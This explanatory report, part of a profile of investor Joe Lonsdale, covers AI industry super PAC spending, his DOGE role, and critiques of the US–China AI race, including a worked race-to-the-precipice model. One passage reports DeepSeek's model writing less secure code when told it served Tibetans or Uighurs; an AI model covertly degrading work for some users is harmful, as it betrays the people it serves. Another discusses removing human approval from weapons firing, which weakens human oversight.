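Lonsdale was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future supports candidates who want a single, light set of national AI rules. Its organizers modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies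 in both parties and punish opponents.

Leading the Future passes funds to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million.

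Lonsdale's disclosed share is much smaller. NOTUS found in federal filings that his company, Lonsdale Enterprises, gave $250,000 to American Mission in late 2025. That is about 0.3% of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. He may have given more to the nonprofit, where outsiders couldn't see it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network said in April it had raised more than $140 million, so at least $59 million lies outside the super PACs' filings. Still, news stories that list him beside Brockman and Andreessen make him sound more important to the group than his known donation does.

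The network used China as an argument much more than Lonsdale did in his own writing on AI law. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, warned of "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind" and said that national security was at stake. The Texas Tribune reported that before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission ran an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, that promised technology investment to "defeat China" and never mentioned AI. Polls showed that most voters were skeptical of AI, so the omission made sense. Gober won the nomination with about $747,000 in help from the group.

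Candidates on the other side of the regulation fight talked about China too. Public First, a rival network with large donations from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. One of its Texas candidates, the Democrat Colin Allred, opposed preemption but wanted export controls on chips, which legally limit their sale to other countries, so that the United States would win the AI race. Because a politician can want to win the race and still want states to regulate AI, voters who heard "defeat China" learned very little about the candidate's position on preemption, the issue Leading the Future cared about.

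The network's largest fight was in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million in a Democratic congressional primary against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The spending may have scared other legislators away from writing AI laws, but it probably didn't gain the network a more favorable vote in Congress.

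The November midterms went worse. American Mission and a newer arm of the network, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7% (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). American Mission's candidate in a close Montana race, Aaron Flint, also conceded. In Florida, Think Big spent about $260,000 on Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who held his seat.

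Most of the network's other general-election money went to safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, described similar spending by the crypto industry as a way of padding its win rate. Such spending can also win goodwill from lawmakers. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that they will probably listen to an industry that has just spent heavily and may do so again. Leading the Future has a little over $20 million left to spend on winning that goodwill.

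Democrats won control of Congress, which makes the kind of preemption law Lonsdale wanted in 2025 less likely. The network as a whole had prepared for this by spending $10.6 million to support Democrats, but Lonsdale's gift went to its Republican arm. He and his colleagues at 8VC also gave most of their other $883,500 in federal contributions to Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Some of those contributions fit his defense business better than his views on AI law. One recipient was Ken Calvert, who chaired the House subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget.

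Lonsdale seems to know that AI is unpopular. In the interview that Podcast Digest summarized, he said that only about 30% of Americans feel positive about AI, compared with 75% to 80% of people in China, and blamed fears about jobs and social media's bad reputation. Andrews found a more local grievance in data centers, which voters sided against in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day she won.

### America PAC and DOGE

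Lonsdale had more influence in the 2024 presidential campaign, at least at the start. He gave $1 million through Lonsdale Enterprises to America PAC, a super PAC supporting Trump that began in May 2024, according to The Columbian's report on the group's first filing. That was about a ninth of the $8.8 million the group had raised by the end of June. The New York Times, in a passage quoted by AlterNet, reported that he played a "key role" and recruited friends as donors, including the founder of the sandwich chain Jimmy John's and Antonio Gracias, a former Tesla director.

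Federal records show Lonsdale's $1 million donation. The account of his leadership role comes from the Times's unnamed sources, though the part about fundraising is credible because several of the people he reportedly recruited did give. Musk, whom the Times described as Lonsdale's friend, said he had created the group himself. He came to dominate it, giving more than $118.5 million by mid-October, according to FactCheck.org's profile *America PAC*. Lonsdale's donation was then less than 1% of the total. Chris Gober, the treasurer who filed the group's paperwork, is a lawyer whom American Mission later supported in Texas.

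America PAC put much of its effort into door-to-door canvassing. In March 2024, the Federal Election Commission had exempted canvassing from the ban on coordination, so the group and the Trump campaign could divide voters between them.

After Trump won, he put Musk in charge of DOGE. Lonsdale advised the effort from outside, and there is no public sign that he held a post there or could direct its staff. Reporters found former Palantir employees recruiting engineers for DOGE in early 2025. Some critics took this as a sign of Lonsdale's influence, but it is weak evidence because Palantir has many former employees, Lonsdale hadn't worked there full-time for years, and the recruiters could just as well have been following Musk or acting on their own.

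In 2025 Lonsdale said he had helped place engineers at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, to speed up its work on AI. This is his most specific claim about his own role, but the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, said it was untrue.

Both sides had a motive to distort the story. A venture capitalist looks more valuable to founders if he can get people into a federal agency, and Lonsdale's forecast of 500 Saronic ships shows he can be careless with claims about his own projects. The department would not have wanted to admit that an investor in health-care companies was choosing staff for the agency that regulates many of them. The FDA moved fast on AI that year and gave its employees an assistant called Elsa in June, but it could have done that without him. Unless someone names the engineers and says who hired them, the claim shouldn't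 count as evidence of his influence.

Lonsdale argued for DOGE mainly as a way to cut waste and bureaucracy. Competition with China doesn't appear to have been an important part of his case, though he could have made the connection, since he thinks slow Pentagon buying helps China. His distrust of regulators, which draws on Hayek and Stigler, would have led him to support DOGE even without concerns about China.

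## What do critics say about treating AI as a race with China?

Most critics of treating AI as a race with China write about the AI industry or the US government, not Lonsdale. They usually have in mind people like Palantir's Alex Karp and the heads of the AI labs. Byline Times and Politsturm attacked Lonsdale by name, but over Iran and Venezuela. Critics of the race also focus largely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Lonsdale is mainly concerned with weapons and factories, so some of their objections don't apply to him.

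### Who gains from the race story

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by Transformer, starts in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his lab needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. In 2024 a campaign with money from a16z said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI."

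Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says America must keep advanced chips away from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins when the whole world builds on American technology. Each position suits the company's business, though both may be sincere, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to restrict chips than people who think it's far off.

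Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI start talking about helping American companies once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The article calls this use of China a shield against regulation. It also says that Eric Schmidt founded a company in 2023 to develop attack drones for Ukraine, which makes him a closer parallel to Lonsdale than the head of any AI lab.

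Shahid Khan Naeem goes further in Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), arguing that the new Cold War gives Silicon Valley "crucial insulation from democracy." He recalls that tech companies disliked the confrontation with China during Trump's first term, when it threatened their sales there, and embraced it later. This suggests a commercial motive, but AI and China's armed forces also improved enormously over the same years, which could have changed the minds of people with no financial stake.

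But an interested party can still be right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a famous 2024 essay on the race with China and then started a hedge fund that bet on the AI boom, which gave him a financial motive for warning about Chinese competition. That competition brought down the fund in July 2026, after the Chinese startup Moonshot released a cheap model that beat American ones on some benchmarks and AI stocks fell.

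The critics have their own interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed think tanks that shaped President Biden's export controls, though that doesn't make Transformer's account of the history wrong.

A motive should mostly affect how much people trust claims they can't check. Readers can compare Lonsdale's shipbuilding figures with a Navy intelligence estimate, though the Navy also wants more ships. His claim about Chaos Industries' cheap interceptor deserves more suspicion, because he has a stake in the company and gave no test results.

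This objection applies to Lonsdale as a seller of weapons. It applies less well to him as an opponent of AI regulation, because his own essays on state laws barely mention China. It applies better to Leading the Future, which he helped to fund.

### Is China running the same race?

Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional advisory commission in April 2026 that the United States and China are in different races. He said American companies want to build the most capable AI at any cost, while the Chinese aim "is to maximize reach" with free models that are good enough for many uses (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues that the race has no finish line because rivals would copy AGI, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear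 monopoly after four years (Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*).

Beijing's main AI policy, AI+, supports this. It promotes using AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other fields, and Transformer found no mention of AGI in it. Beijing's behavior over chips is better evidence, because governments don't always publish their real aims. Washington loosened its export controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the US commerce secretary said China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Beijing was making companies seek approval for such purchases and pushing them toward Chinese chips. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate forever would probably have bought every chip it could.

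The claim that China isn't racing to AGI is a fair description of Beijing's policy so far, but not of China's best labs, which are more ambitious than the government. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson reports that a leaked transcript from May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal, and that other labs talk on earnings calls about AI that improves itself. Chorzempa called himself an outlier, but he was describing what the companies themselves say.

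Chinese labs are not far behind. Lohn said Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year, while Graylin put the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Lohn's figure is probably more accurate, because public comparisons leave out models that American labs have not released. Anthropic, for example, was then withholding its strongest model, Mythos, from general release. China already leads in open models, which anyone can download and run. It is further behind in chips, by one or two generations according to Graylin.

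Some hawks, including Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyere of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agree that China is competing on scale and price but are still alarmed. In Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), Picarsic and de La Bruyere argue that if the world comes to depend on Chinese AI, Beijing will be able to shape markets, societies and what people believe.

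People who treat AI as a race with China overstate how much control an open model gives its maker. Lohn notes that American companies use Chinese models partly because they can run them on their own servers, where Beijing can't read the data or switch the model off. But a model can still carry hidden flaws. He cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Physical products are a bigger worry, because a drone maker that depends on Chinese motors needs new ones every month.

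This objection counts against people who expect the first country with AGI to win permanently. Lonsdale doesn't expect that, so it hardly affects his argument. It may even support it, because he warns about a China that puts good-enough AI into factories and drones. Graylin, who rejects the idea of a race, also sounds like Lonsdale when he discusses the Pentagon. He writes that certifying a model for secret military work can take over a year, and that American forces reportedly planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

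### Does racing make AI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

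A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with invented numbers, the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and the trailing team has 0.7, each team knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5.

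1. Both teams choose a safety level of 0.9. The leader scores 0 and the trailing team scores −0.2, so the leader wins and the risk of disaster is 10%. The trailing team's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
2. The trailing team cuts its safety level to 0.65. It now scores 0.05 and wins, and its expected payoff rises to 0.65. The risk of disaster rises to 35%.
3. The leader cuts its own safety level until the trailing team no longer gains by undercutting it. This happens at 0.4. To win from there, the trailing team would have to go below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2, and it can already expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing. The leader wins, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

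The leader would have won anyway if both teams had stayed careful, so the race's only effect has been to raise the risk of disaster from 10% to 60%.

In general, the leader's safety level settles at the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the gap to 0.4 in this example would double the safety level to 0.8 and cut the risk to 20%. Halving enmity would do the same. Adding teams raises the risk, since the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader.

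Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if no race exists yet, because it can frighten governments into starting one and makes them less willing to discuss risks or share safety work. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the White House's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance," had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

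The usual reply is that if America slows down alone, a less careful rival will take the lead. The second step of the example shows how that could happen. But the example also shows that the reply is incomplete, because the risk of disaster is 35% if the rival wins and 60% in a full race. The leader still prefers to race, since it expects a payoff of 0.4 from racing and only 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 from letting the rival win. Someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would prefer that the leader let the rival win.

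A larger lead reverses this. With a gap of 0.4, racing carries a 20% risk, while a trailing team trying to beat a careful leader would have to accept a risk of more than 50%. This is probably the best safety argument for staying well ahead of China. It is also a reason to support export controls. In April 2026, the security analyst Dmitry Alperovitch urged Congress to enforce them more strictly (Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*). But export controls may increase enmity as well as the gap. If they doubled both, the risk would stay at 60%.

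The model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything. If Graylin is right that leads are temporary, teams have less to gain by cutting corners. The model also doesn't specify where the runner-up is, and the leading American lab's closest rival is usually another American lab. Graylin cites data from Cursor, a coding tool whose most-used AI model changed nearly every month in 2025. Beating China would not ease the competition among American labs, but safety rules that bound them all equally would help, and a lead of several months over China leaves some time for such rules.

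Slowing down might also shrink the American lead less than people fear. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. If so, a slowdown by American labs would leave them with less to copy. How much this would slow them is uncertain, because labs only a few months behind could probably make a good deal of progress on their own.

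Most of this criticism arguably doesn't apply to Lonsdale. He doesn't see an AI takeover as a near-term question, and the United States can build more boats without making them less safe. But the criticism does apply to his case for letting weapons fire with less human approval. He wants to drop a safeguard because an enemy without it would shoot faster. If China reasons the same way, both countries lose the safeguard and neither gains an advantage.

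### Can rivals in a race still make agreements?

The last objection is that governments that see AI as a race will treat any limit on it as a defeat. This nearly happened in 2026, when Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering to help America (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

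Despite their competition over AI, the United States and China published the same two commitments after Xi's visit to Washington in September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," while the Chinese text used "AI." Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

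Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This claim rests on Bessent's spoken account. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

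Race framing didn't prevent an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and the meeting went ahead. But the two governments' written agreement in September contained only a promise to talk and a way to get in touch, and neither had to give up anything in the race for it. The objection may still be right about agreements that would require one side to give something up.

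Graylin objects to treating AI competition with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He prefers to compare it to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only hares alone, so each will cooperate if he trusts the other. The stag hunt is a good description of a safety agreement that both countries want. It fits weapons less well, because a country that secretly kept its autonomous weapons after the other gave them up would have an advantage. Graylin accepts that national security is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where countries cooperate only if each can see what the other does and respond.

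Defenders of the race reply that strength makes rivals willing to negotiate. Their best example is Ronald Reagan, whose buildup Lonsdale admires. The United States deployed new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating that class of weapon. But a country that is far ahead has less reason to accept limits, and the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers.

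The 2026 talks don't settle the matter, because both sides can cite them as support. Bessent said American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had sought the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Public alarm about AI may have contributed more to the talks than either country's strength, since the September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation.

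For Lonsdale, the scope of the Shenzhen understanding is what matters. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would seem to include every shot. He then says that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Under the second version, an officer could approve an attack and leave thousands of armed boats to choose their own targets, which is close to what Lonsdale wants.
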